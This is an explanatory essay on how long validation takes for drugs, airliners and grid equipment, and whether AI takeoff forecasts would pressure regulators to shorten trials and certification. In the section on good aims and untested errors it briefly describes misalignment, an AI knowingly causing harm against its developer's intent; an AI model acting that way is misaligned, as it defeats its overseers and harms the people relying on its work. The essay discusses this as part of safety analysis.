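# Validation timelines and AI release cycles in medicine, aviation and the power grid

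## What is validation, and why would a fast AI takeoff put it under strain?

Validation is the gathering of evidence that a product is safe and works in real conditions of use. For a new medicine, an airliner or a piece of power grid equipment, it usually takes years, and people do not depend on the product until most of that work is complete. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, replace their models every few months, often after days or weeks of testing. This difference becomes important when AI models run inside medical devices and grid controls, or when they design new drugs and machines faster than anyone can test them. Some forecasters expect AI to speed up technology greatly within a few years. If that happens, someone will have to decide how much of the slow testing to keep.

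### Four terms and an electricity meter

People often use "validation" loosely for any kind of approval or checking, but it differs from verification, which checks that a product meets its written specification. Suppose a manufacturer specifies that a new household electricity meter must measure energy to within one per cent, for any current up to 60 amps, between −25 and 55 °C. Engineers verify the meter by running currents through it on a bench and confirming that every reading is within one per cent. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as proof that a product can meet each "shall" statement in its requirements.

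Next the firm installs the meter in a few hundred homes, beside a second meter of known accuracy, and in some homes the new meter reads a third too high. The error comes from dimmer switches. A dimmed lamp draws current in short spikes, which the meter miscounts because its specification described only smooth waves. The meter has passed verification but failed validation, which NASA defines as showing that a product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with summarizing the distinction in 1984 as building the right product (validation) versus building the product right (verification).

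A product can also fail verification and still serve its purpose. A meter that drifts by two per cent at −25 °C fails, but in a town without frost it would bill every household correctly for decades.

In slides for a symposium of systems engineers, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) apply both checks to the requirements as well as to the product, which explains what went wrong with the dimmers. A requirement can be clear and complete and still misrepresent what the customer needs. The one per cent rule was easy to test, but it didn't match the conditions in many customers' homes. They also note that a 2006 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manual defines validation more narrowly, so the word may not mean the same thing in a regulator's document as it does here.

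Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the required standard. If that standard also assumes smooth current, the authority will certify the faulty meter in good faith. An excellent meter may have no certificate because its maker never applied for one.

Qualification is the set of tests that equipment must pass before a utility will install it. These tests tend to be harsher than ordinary use. NASA runs its qualification tests for spacecraft at higher than normal levels to find out how much margin a design has and how it behaves in the worst case. A utility on a stormy coast might subject an electricity meter to voltage surges and salt spray, and reject a certified model because its circuit board corrodes. Another model might pass those tests and still overcharge every house with a dimmer switch, because the tests didn't include one.

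A fault similar to the dimmer fault has occurred with AI in hospitals. The software company Epic made a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which argues that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, the tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of the model's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which would mean that someone had already noticed the condition. The test data contained that information, but in hospitals it did not yet exist when a warning would have been useful. The essay calls those early tests internal validation, but they were not validation in the sense used here, because they did not reproduce the conditions of use.

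### Where the years go

The time before a product enters service has four parts: building up exposure, waiting for delayed effects to appear (latency), completing the engineering and documents, and waiting in the regulator's queue. These parts overlap, but it is useful to distinguish them because a change that shortens one may not shorten another.

Exposure is the total use observed in a test. It is measured in patient-years for a drug, flight hours for an aircraft and meter-years for the meter. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 1,000 meter-years. On average, a trial of 100 meters will show it once in ten years, and a trial of 10,000 meters once in about five weeks. A firm with enough money can therefore build up exposure quickly by testing more units at once.

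Latency is the time between a cause and the first visible harm, and here money is no help. If a capacitor inside the meter begins to fail only after six years, 10,000 meters on trial will look perfect for six years, and so would ten million. The arithmetic is short. Take a fault that begins to appear after *L* years and from then on strikes once per *E* unit-years. A trial of *N* units needs about *L* + *E*/*N* years to see it once. With *L* at 6 and *E* at 1,000, a trial of 100 meters takes 16 years and a trial of 10,000 takes 6.1. Adding meters shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first where it was. (Engineers can bake a meter in an oven to age it faster. They are then relying on a theory of what heat does to capacitors, and the theory may not cover the fault that matters.)

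Engineering and paperwork also take time. People design the tests, fix the problems they reveal, rerun the tests and write the file for the regulator. Much of this is thinking and writing, which AI could plausibly do faster. The finished file then waits in a queue at the regulator, which produces no evidence. More examiners would shorten the wait without reducing safety, though rushing their reviews might compromise it.

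Suppose a product needs ten years: four for engineering and documents, one for regulatory review and five for observing units in use, with no overlap. If AI makes the engineering and paperwork ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 years, and observation grows from half of the schedule to nearly four fifths. There is then little left to shorten except the observation period.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect this kind of unevenness across all of science. They forecast a century of technological progress within a decade, but think AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. They point out that speeding up technology is like slowing down whatever cannot speed up with it. Drug regulators would be among those slowed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a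 tenfold acceleration to a century of ordinary technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Takeoff of intermediate speed

"Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Bostrom models the rate of improvement as the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Progress may speed up sharply once most of that effort comes from the AI itself. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but the guide's writer did not find his argument convincing.

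Validation comes under strain mainly in a takeoff of intermediate speed, lasting from a few months to a few years. That is long enough for a company to design a new drug or grid controller, manufacture it and sell it widely, but too short to show how a capacitor holds up over six years. If takeoff lasts for decades, trials can run their course and regulators see several generations of products come and go. If it is over in a weekend, factories have no time to retool, so they can't produce an undertested airliner.

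In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year of the full automation of coding, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those forecasts leave a 30% chance for the middle case, a takeoff of one to three years, and 40% for something longer. The model alone gave 26% for under one year and 43% for under three. Lifland raised both numbers by judgement, partly because the model left out AI's effect on hardware research and production. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the model to allow for the time it takes to train a new system before anyone benefits from better software, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. The group says its forecasts assume progress as fast as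 is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

More recent evidence has moved the expected start earlier. METR, an outside evaluator, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. On that basis, they expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

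Outsiders can check only part of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns AI research, so it doesn't measure how fast anyone can develop drugs or aircraft. Automating white-collar work would not by itself shorten a six-year wait for a capacitor to fail.

That last point is also the basis of the main objection to the scenario. *Superintelligence 6* mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's view that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much, because progress soon runs into slower processes. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute goes further, rejecting fast takeoff and predicting that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades even if AI methods themselves improve arbitrarily fast. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that taught itself chess in hours by learning from its own experience.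 Self-driving cars needed more than two decades to go through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving, because safety limited how far each round could expand on the last. The essay predicts that rules such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices will keep AI adoption slow in high-stakes uses. It also argues that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow experiments on people to scale up rapidly.

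The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that some experiments are slow and that AI does not make them fast. On validation, they disagree about whether institutions will keep waiting for the results. How long a fault takes to appear depends on the material or the body, but the requirement to wait is a rule that legislatures and regulators can change. If the rules hold, a takeoff of intermediate speed leaves many inventions waiting for trials and causes few extra accidents. The essay's cases come from decades when nobody had a thousand promising new products to release at once, so they are only moderate evidence of whether the rules would hold if somebody did.

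### Good aims and untested errors

Validation would come under strain even without AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, the subject of much of the discussion of AI risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it causes harm without realising it. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out.

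Even if developers solved misalignment, and an AI's goals for patients exactly matched the patients' own, it could still propose a drug that damages the liver of one user in 5,000 after three years of treatment. Good aims would not be enough to foresee that harm, even for a gifted chemist. An honest designer reports its doubts and bad results, but it cannot report a problem it does not suspect. The worry is that people will come to depend on a capable, well-meaning AI's flawed design before the first signs of the error appear.

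Shah and colleagues are fairly relaxed about AI mistakes. Because a mistake involves no adversary, they expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as it has on human ones. They also suggest making the AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically before they take effect, and releasing it in stages. But they reserve the term "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity. A drug that injured ten thousand people would probably not qualify, though any medicines regulator would consider it a disaster.

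The argument for worrying less about mistakes holds as long as the testing takes place, and testing takes calendar time. A staged rollout, in which a small group gets the product first and others follow if no harm appears, will catch the six-year capacitor only if the first stage lasts six years. Yet the same paper treats as plausible a runaway acceleration in research that would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react to them.

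### AI inside the product, and AI as its designer

The grid agent and the liver-damaging drug pose different problems for a regulator, because AI is a working part of the system in use on the grid but only helped design the drug. The meter could be either kind of product. A firm might build a model into it to recognise failing appliances, or might ask a model to design an ordinary circuit that contains no AI.

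An AI inside a product, such as Epic's sepsis tool, keeps making decisions after the sale, in situations its testers may never have tried. Its developer may also want to replace the model within months, and evidence about the old model does not automatically apply to the new one.

A product designed by an AI can be as fixed as any other. The molecule in a tablet stays the same for as long as the drug is sold, so evidence about it keeps its value, and the liver reacts to it in the same way whether a person or an AI designed it. But AI may produce new designs faster than hospitals can enrol patients to test them, and each drug's effects will still take just as long to appear.

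Errors also differ in how easily people can reverse them. An operator who finds a fault in a grid controller's new model may be able to restore the previous version the same day, but a patient who has taken a drug for two years cannot undo that exposure. Some products will raise both problems, such as an insulin pump that one AI designed and another controls. The pump's hardware and its controller then each need separate evidence.

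## How is a drug tested before approval, and how much of that time is waiting for results?

In the United States, a new drug goes through laboratory and animal tests, three phases of human trials and a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These steps are the same whether a chemist or an AI designed the molecule. In 2025 the median time from the first human trial to approval was 10 years, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs clinical trials for drug companies and sells data about them. Less than half of that time is spent waiting to see what the drug does to patients.

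### The stages

Researchers first look for a molecule that acts on the disease in cells. They then give it to animals, normally a rodent and one other species, to learn which organs it harms and at what dose. This usually takes several years. Some animal work continues alongside the human trials. If people will take the drug for years, researchers typically dose rats for about two years, most of a rat's life, and look for tumours.

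Animal results help a company choose a safe first dose for humans, but they are a poor guide to whether the drug will work. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 paper, reports that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering human trials have failed since the 1960s, and attributes about 77% of the reported failures to biology. The paper replies to a critic who puts more of the blame on companies' decisions and on economics. Under either explanation, human trials remain unpredictable despite sixty years of better laboratory science.

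To start those trials, the company files an investigational new drug application (IND), and the FDA has 30 days to object. Preparing the application takes far longer. Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* puts the average time between a company's preliminary meeting with the FDA and its IND filing at more than a year.

The table below lists the stages. The Phase 1 durations come from FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). The Phase 2 and 3 durations are McKinsey estimates for 2021, which appear in Fortrea's *Reducing White Space* (2026). The success rates for all three phases come from IntuitionLabs' *Drug development timeline challenges*. Fortrea and IntuitionLabs both sell services to drug developers, so they have some interest in trials looking slow.

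| Stage | Purpose | Usual size | Duration | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | Find a promising molecule and its harmful doses | Cells, two animal species | Several years | Few |
| Phase 1 | Find a tolerable dose; measure absorption | 20–100 people, often healthy | Up to 2 years in the US, 9 months in China | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Look for benefit; choose a dose | Up to several hundred patients | 41 months | 28% |
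| Phase 3 | Prove benefit; find the commoner harms | Several hundred to several thousand patients | 44 months | 55% |
| FDA review | Weigh benefits against risks | The company's file | About a year | Roughly 90% |
| After approval | Find rare and late harms | Everyone who takes the drug | No fixed end | – |

Multiplying the success rates for the three phases gives about 7%. The data firm Citeline gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval, down from 10.4% in 2014, as pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* reports. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the FDA approves about nine in ten of the drugs that reach its review, which is where the last percentage in the table comes from. The odds also vary fourfold by disease, from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory disease, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

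Phase 2 stops the largest share of drugs because it is usually the first serious test of whether a drug helps people who have the disease. AI has not yet changed that. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' AI-enabled drugs with other drugs from similar companies. The AI-enabled drugs had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, well above the others, but did no better in Phase 2, and too few have finished Phase 3 to compare. The sample is small. Most of these companies used AI to design a molecule against an already known biological target, and a well-designed molecule still fails if its target has little effect on the disease.

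### Where the ten years go

*Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, puts the total at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Published figures allow a rough division of the 120 months.

Recruitment takes the largest identifiable share of the time. According to the same article, a trial takes 16.3 months to enrol its patients, so three trials in a row would need about 49 months. This counts as exposure time, since patient-years add up only as patients join. Fortrea reports that 85% of trials miss their enrolment targets. Cancer trials are especially slow to fill, and IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) attributes the recent increase largely to the number of cancer trials.

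The gaps between trials come next, when the company analyses results, decides whether to spend more money, designs the next trial and signs contracts with hospitals. This work is mostly engineering and paperwork. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) puts the gaps at 17 months in total, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they have since grown by three months, which makes the total about 20 months. The regulator's queue takes another 12 months.

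That leaves about 39 months, a third of the total, for treating patients and following them up. Only this part depends strictly on biology. The estimate could be too high, because it includes some time for opening hospital sites and cleaning data. It could also be too low, because Phase 1 trials fill faster than the median and doctors in any trial are already observing the first patients while they recruit the last.

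Other evidence also suggests that biology does not determine much of the time. The FDA says Phase 1 trials that may take two years in the United States take nine months in China, although volunteers there absorb a tablet no faster. The agency blames ethics reviews, contracts with trial sites and slow enrolment for delays after it has allowed a trial to start. Companies can also shorten the gaps between trials. *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed*, a Tufts University study published in Applied Clinical Trials, covers drugs approved between 2008 and 2018 without an expedited review. In 82% of these programs, an average of 17 months passed between Phase 2 and Phase 3. In the other 18% there was no gap, because the company had started Phase 3 before Phase 2 ended.

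### Semaglutide

Semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic, is a weekly injection that imitates a gut hormone. Its Danish maker, Novo Nordisk, took roughly ten years to bring it from first human dose to approval for type 2 diabetes.

| Dates | Step | Length |
|---|---|---|
| About 2007 to mid-2008 | First human doses (Phase 1) | About a year |
| June 2008 to February 2009 | Phase 2: 415 patients, 12 weeks of treatment | 8 months |
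| February 2009 to February 2013 | Small studies and preparation for Phase 3 | 4 years |
| February 2013 to March 2016 | Phase 3, including a cardiovascular trial | 3 years |
| March to 5 December 2016 | Analysis and application | 9 months |
| 5 December 2016 to 5 December 2017 | FDA review, ending in approval | 1 year |

The longest period was the four-year gap before Phase 3. Patients spent 12 weeks on treatment in Phase 2 and two years in the longest Phase 3 trial. Nobody could have shortened that waiting without changing the trials, but it took up less than a quarter of the decade.

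The longest trial, SUSTAIN 6, was run because of an earlier diabetes drug. The FDA approved rosiglitazone (Avandia) in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Blood sugar is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. People with diabetes often die of heart disease, and a drug could lower their blood sugar while harming their hearts. In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack on rosiglitazone, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%.

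The finding was shaky because it rested on 158 heart attacks, in trials that mostly were not designed to study the heart. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the danger. But the controversy had shown that eight years after approval, with the drug in wide use, nobody had the data to settle whether it caused heart attacks.

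In December 2008 the FDA therefore told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval. Makers that could not yet rule out a 30% increase had to do so after approval. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval, and eventually below 1.3.

The more heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths a trial records, the narrower that interval is. If the drug is harmless and half the patients take a placebo, a trial needs about (6.48 / ln *R*)² such events for a 90% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of *R*. That is 122 events for a ratio of 1.8 and 611 for 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, ruling out 1.8 takes about 6,100 patient-years and ruling out 1.3 takes about 30,500. The 2008 rule let companies sell the drug after collecting a fifth of the patient-years needed for the stricter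 limit.

SUSTAIN 6 followed 3,297 patients for two years, or about 6,600 patient-years. Cardiovascular events occurred in 6.6% of patients on semaglutide and 8.9% of those on placebo. The ratio was 0.74, with an upper confidence bound of 0.95, so the drug met both limits at once. Complications of diabetic eye disease were more common on semaglutide, affecting 3.0% of patients compared with 1.8% on placebo.

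The extra trial, SUSTAIN 6, probably added little time. Novo Nordisk started it before the other main Phase 3 trials, and it finished only a few months after they were largely over, at the end of 2015. A trial twice as large could have finished in one year, but it would have missed any harm that first appears in the second year.

In March 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the rule, because none of the completed trials had shown a rise in heart attacks or strokes. In its draft, the agency instead asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, and some of the patients had to have heart or kidney disease. Regulators do sometimes relax a requirement in response to evidence, but in this case the evidence took more than a decade to collect.

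### Legal shortcuts

US law offers faster routes for drugs against serious diseases. Under priority review, the FDA aims to decide in six months instead of ten. For a new molecule, both periods start after a 60-day check of the application, which is why semaglutide's standard review took a year. Priority review shortens only the wait for a decision and does not let companies postpone any evidence until after approval.

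Breakthrough designation, which Congress created in 2012, is for drugs whose early results in patients suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. FDA staff advise the company closely on its trials and can review parts of the application as they arrive. This mainly shortens the time spent on engineering and documents. The designation does not lower the standard of proof, but the FDA may advise that a smaller trial is enough, in which case patients have less exposure to the drug before approval.

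Accelerated approval is the only one of the three routes that shortens the wait for results before approval, and it does so by moving that wait to after the drug is on sale. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that since 1992 this route has let companies use a surrogate endpoint to predict the benefit, then run a confirmatory trial. A cancer drug might reach patients because it shrinks tumours, which doctors can see in months, before anyone knows whether it lengthens lives. Some of these drugs later prove not to work. Since the end of 2022 the FDA has been able to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug.

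Companies also use surrogates outside that route. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a JAMA study of two decades of cancer drug approvals in adults. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. Regular approval does not carry the same duty to confirm the benefit afterwards.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

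The largest change is to pivotal trials, which a company relies on to prove that its drug works. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would by default require one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials. The confirmatory evidence might be laboratory work on how the drug acts, or data from a related disease. At the time, Marty Makary was FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran the agency's center for vaccines and other biological products.

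Prasad and Makary concede that two trials protect better against lucky results. A drug with no effect has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. If companies tested 500 useless drugs, about 12 would pass a single trial and probably none would pass both. But they argue that companies rarely test inert substances now, that biological evidence can make up for the lack of a second trial, and that a second trial helps little if both have a poor control group or a dubious endpoint. They would still ask for more trials where the drug's mechanism is unclear or the outcome is a surrogate.

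For some diseases, the change is smaller than it sounds. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reports that about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the past five years already won approval on a single study. Drugs for common diseases, which very large numbers of people take, stand to benefit most. Former senior FDA officials also objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

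Running one trial instead of two may not save much time if the company would have run both at once, though it would save some recruitment and a lot of money (Prasad and Makary put a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million). The reduction in patients' exposure to the drug is more certain. The FDA's June draft guideline, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), acknowledges that a trial can be big enough to prove a benefit yet too small or short to show that the drug is safe, in which case the company may need a larger, longer or additional trial. If the FDA applies that caution strictly, a drug like semaglutide would still need thousands of patient-years of exposure. The draft is not binding, and the comment period closed on 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*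 (2026).

Operation TrialBlazer, which the US health department launched in June 2026, includes several measures intended to shorten the time before and during Phase 1. In its outline of the plan, the FDA (2026) says some companies submit more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires, and that submitting only what is necessary can save 6 to 12 months. That would reduce the time spent on engineering and documents.

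The expedited IND pilot, which opened to applications on 15 September, would also shorten the preparation for a trial. Companies in the pilot will prepare their IND with a research institution, and the FDA will review parts of it as they arrive, so that staff catch problems before the 30-day review begins. The pilot will also test whether such partnerships speed up the steps after the FDA permits a trial, which could bring patients in sooner. The FDA (2026) says China and Australia complete first human trials much faster, and its acting commissioner at the time, Kyle Diamantas, promised to "keep our country ahead of global competitors without compromising patient safety". Competition between countries is thus already an official reason to speed up drug testing, though this pilot doesn't shorten the time spent observing patients.

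The pilot has no results yet. The FDA planned to tell applicants by 18 December whether they had been accepted, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA unveils framework for its expedited IND pilot* (2026). Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI clinical trial company QuantHealth, doubts that faster regulation is enough. He told Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, that strong trial design also matters and that companies often fall short on it.

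To shorten the wait for review, the FDA announced a voucher scheme in June 2025 that aims to review drugs serving national priorities in one to two months. However, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before. A shortage of staff could lengthen the wait despite the vouchers.

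The FDA's leadership is unsettled too. Makary has resigned, and Prasad's center has a new director. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time on 1 December, and that some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent chief for the rest of President Trump's term. Since 1997 the law has allowed the FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence but has not required it to, so a later commissioner could go back to asking for two.

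## What fills the years it takes to certify an airliner?

An airliner can take longer than a drug to reach its users, but far less of that time is spent observing it in use. Boeing launched the 777X, the newest version of its large twin-engine 777, in 2013 and planned to deliver the first one in 2020. In late November 2026 it still had no type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of a design. According to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), the test fleet had flown just over 4,800 hours by July. A single long-haul jet flies about that many hours in a year of airline service.

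### From application to certificate

The manufacturer first applies to the FAA and explains its design. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of rules that the aircraft must meet. Under *14 C.F.R. Subpart B—Type Certificates*, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, these are normally the rules in force on the date of the application, so engineers know which rules to design for. But an airliner application is valid for only five years, and a company that needs longer may have to meet newer rules.

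When existing rules don't cover a new technology, the FAA writes special conditions, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to the regulations. For example, the 777X has wingtips that fold upwards so that it fits at ordinary airport gates, and no rule covered an attempted takeoff with the wingtips folded. In 2018 the FAA issued special conditions that require, among other things, a warning to the crew and a way to prevent takeoff if the wingtips are not locked in place.

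For each rule, the manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance, whether by analysis, simulation, inspection, ground test or flight test. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), FAA staff evaluate these plans before the main tests. This makes it harder for a company to choose a test just because its aircraft passes it. Nobody could fly every combination of weight, weather and failure, so much of the evidence is analysis, and tests then check the calculations.

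Ground tests start well before the first flight. Boeing began running the 777X's systems together in a laboratory named Airplane Zero in June 2018, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Boeing 777X testing program history*. In a static test, engineers load a complete airframe to 150% of the highest load they expect in service. The wings of the smaller 787 flexed upwards by about 25 feet (7.6 metres) in this test, according to Boeing's *787 Quality Information*. The 777X's fuselage split in September 2019 at 99% of the required load, but Boeing did not expect the failure to delay the aircraft much.

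The FAA issues a Type Inspection Authorization before its own pilots and engineers join the flight tests. The tests include situations that most crews will never face. Boeing's *Heat is on* (2026) describes a test in which pilots accelerated a 777-9, the first model of the 777X, to about 190 knots at its maximum takeoff weight and then braked to a stop. The brakes reached 2,500 °F (about 1,370 °C). The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also requires an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine to fly at least 300 hours to check its reliability.

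Most of this is verification, since it checks the aircraft against written rules. The cockpit evaluations come closer to validation. More than 200 airline pilots took part in simulator sessions with surprise malfunctions, according to Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026). These sessions can show whether ordinary crews react as the designers assumed.

At the end, someone must confirm that the evidence shows compliance with each rule. The FAA then issues the type certificate. It also approves the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

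### The work that the FAA delegates

The FAA leaves much of this checking to the manufacturer. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of Boeing employees acts for the agency. Its members can approve data, inspect test parts and make many of the compliance findings. The FAA still decides the certification basis, the special conditions and whether to issue the certificate. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than the FAA's do, and the agency would need far more staff to do everything itself. However, the unit's members have a conflict of interest because their employer wants the certificate.

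*The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification*, from GAMA, a trade association of aircraft makers, aims for progressively less direct FAA involvement. The two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 led to more. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing some of these certificates, alternating by week. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets over eight months, and it returned the task to Boeing in July. This is decent evidence about inspecting finished aircraft under close supervision, but it is little evidence about whether employees would challenge a design that their managers want to keep.

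### One in a billion

The more harm a failure would do, the rarer it has to be. The same scale decides how thoroughly developers must test software.

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set share |
| Major: much smaller safety margin, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
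| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | Also both outcomes of every decision |
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | Also the separate effect of each condition |

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the one-in-a-billion limit as the kind of number that AI regulation lacks. Regulators derived the limit roughly from accident rates at the time. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. The limit applies to each failure separately, so the risk for the whole aircraft is higher.

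No manufacturer could fly enough hours before delivery to measure a failure rate this low, so engineers calculate it. Suppose two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. If they fail independently, the chance is 1 in 10 billion per hour, within the limit of 1 in 1 billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared software error, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and they spend much of the safety analysis looking for shared causes. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

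### Software without a failure rate

Engineers can use records of earlier valves to estimate how often a valve will fail. Software doesn't wear out, so an error in it is present from the first flight and causes trouble whenever certain inputs occur. Nobody knows in advance how often they will. Aviation therefore relies on DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that prescribes how developers write and check software, rather than requiring a measured failure rate.

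According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the central requirement at level A is that developers trace every system requirement down to code and tests, and every piece of code back up to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works.

Developers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels carry weight and either the wheels are spinning or the altimeter reads below ten feet. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough. With 20 separate conditions, the minimum is 21 tests out of about a million combinations, which keeps testing practical but can leave most combinations untested.

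A program can pass all of this and still do the wrong thing, like the electricity meter that miscounted dimmed lamps. Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software developed and certified under the standard, but this is true only if one excludes the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software followed its specification in both crashes.

Ordinary code that an AI wrote can go through the same process, since people can still trace it to requirements and test it. Zietsman explains that the process does not work for a neural network inside the aircraft, because the network's behaviour comes from training data and nobody can trace it to requirements line by line.

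### The fatigue test

An airframe that survives one extreme load may still crack after tens of thousands of ordinary flights. The European Union's rule, EASA's *CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, therefore requires a limit on each design's flights or hours. A full-scale test must show that widespread fatigue damage will not occur within that limit. The US rule is nearly identical.

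For this test, Boeing put the fourth 777-9 it built into a rig (Boeing, *Bending the 777-9*, 2026). Hydraulic machinery loads the wings and fuselage while the cabin pressure rises and falls, and each cycle simulates a flight from gate to gate. Most cycles represent short flights in calm weather, and a few represent long flights through thunderstorms over mountains. Boeing plans 120,000 cycles, which it counts as more than three lifetimes. The extra lifetimes allow for aircraft that are weaker than the test airframe or are used more heavily.

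The rig averages about 160 cycles a day. A 777 in service makes about 700 flights a year, according to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*, so the rig ages the structure more than 80 times as fast. This works because fatigue depends mainly on how often the structure bends, and much less on its age. Corrosion takes years to develop, and bending the wings faster doesn't speed it up.

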